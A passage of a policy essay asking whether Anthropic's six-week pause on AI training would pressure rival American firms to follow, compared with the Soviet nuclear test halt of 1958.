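The ban that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted would remove the need for American companies to match one another's pauses, because all of them would have to stop at once. In September it had little chance of passing. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive and thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

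Even an unlikely ban gives companies some reason to hold back voluntarily. That pressure should grow in January, when the Democrats take control of Congress. But it falls on the whole industry, so a company might hope that its competitors' pauses will satisfy legislators and that it won't have to pause itself.

### What the public wants

Berkowitz wrote in September, 51 days before the midterm elections, that people were panicked about AI doom scenarios and that legislators suddenly saw an advantage in cracking down.

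People can worry about AI and still doubt that the companies' pauses are real, or think no better of a company for pausing. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might see a six-week delay as a brave decision, a publicity stunt or far too little.

Public worry about AI doesn't automatically become pressure to stop training. In *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Superville and Tang (2026) write that AI is a major election issue partly because Americans of both parties blame data centres for taking farmland and water and raising electricity bills. A company can pause a training run without closing a data centre, so a voter angry about electricity bills would have no particular reason to favour a company that paused over one that didn't.

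People in much of Asia tend to be more hopeful about AI than people in Europe and North America. American companies are therefore likely to feel more public pressure than their Asian competitors to match a pause.

### How far the conditions of 1958 are present

Washington found it hard to ignore the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1958 because people were afraid of the tests, the demand to stop them was simple, and the United States visibly refused it. Each of these conditions has a parallel in AI.

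Fear of AI is widespread, and after the summer's breaches it no longer rests only on predictions. But people who fear AI often use it too, whereas a nuclear test could spread fallout to anyone and gave nobody abroad much benefit. Customers rushed to use Astra even after OpenAI had rated it Critical for cyberattack skill.

The demand for AI restraint is much less simple than "Stop testing", which fitted on a placard and which anyone could understand. The employees' letter asks for tools that might later make a slowdown possible, and Altman's kind of pacing is compatible with rapid progress. A demand such as "no new pretraining run before February" would be clearer, but most people don't know what pretraining is.

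Trump and Johnson rejected a slowdown on television, and Zuckerberg and Huang did so in public statements. But the public cannot watch a company act on that refusal, as everyone could see the American tests in the Pacific in 1958. Meta or Google can start a training run without anyone outside noticing, and the public sees the result only months later, as a new product.

AI companies also have no equivalent of the allies whose voters worried Dulles. Employees come closest, since a company that loses its best researchers falls behind even if it never pauses. But a researcher who leaves over safety concerns has to find a more careful employer, and that gets harder if every leading company says it supports pacing.

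Scientists also advised the Eisenhower administration that an inspected halt would leave the United States in a good position. An AI company can expect such advice only if it leads its competitors and everyone else stops too.

Finally, pressure takes time to build. The Soviet Union went nearly five months without testing between its announcement and Eisenhower's offer. Anthropic's delay may last only six weeks. A new Congress could ask Google and Meta at a hearing in January why they had not matched the delay, but by then Anthropic might have resumed training.
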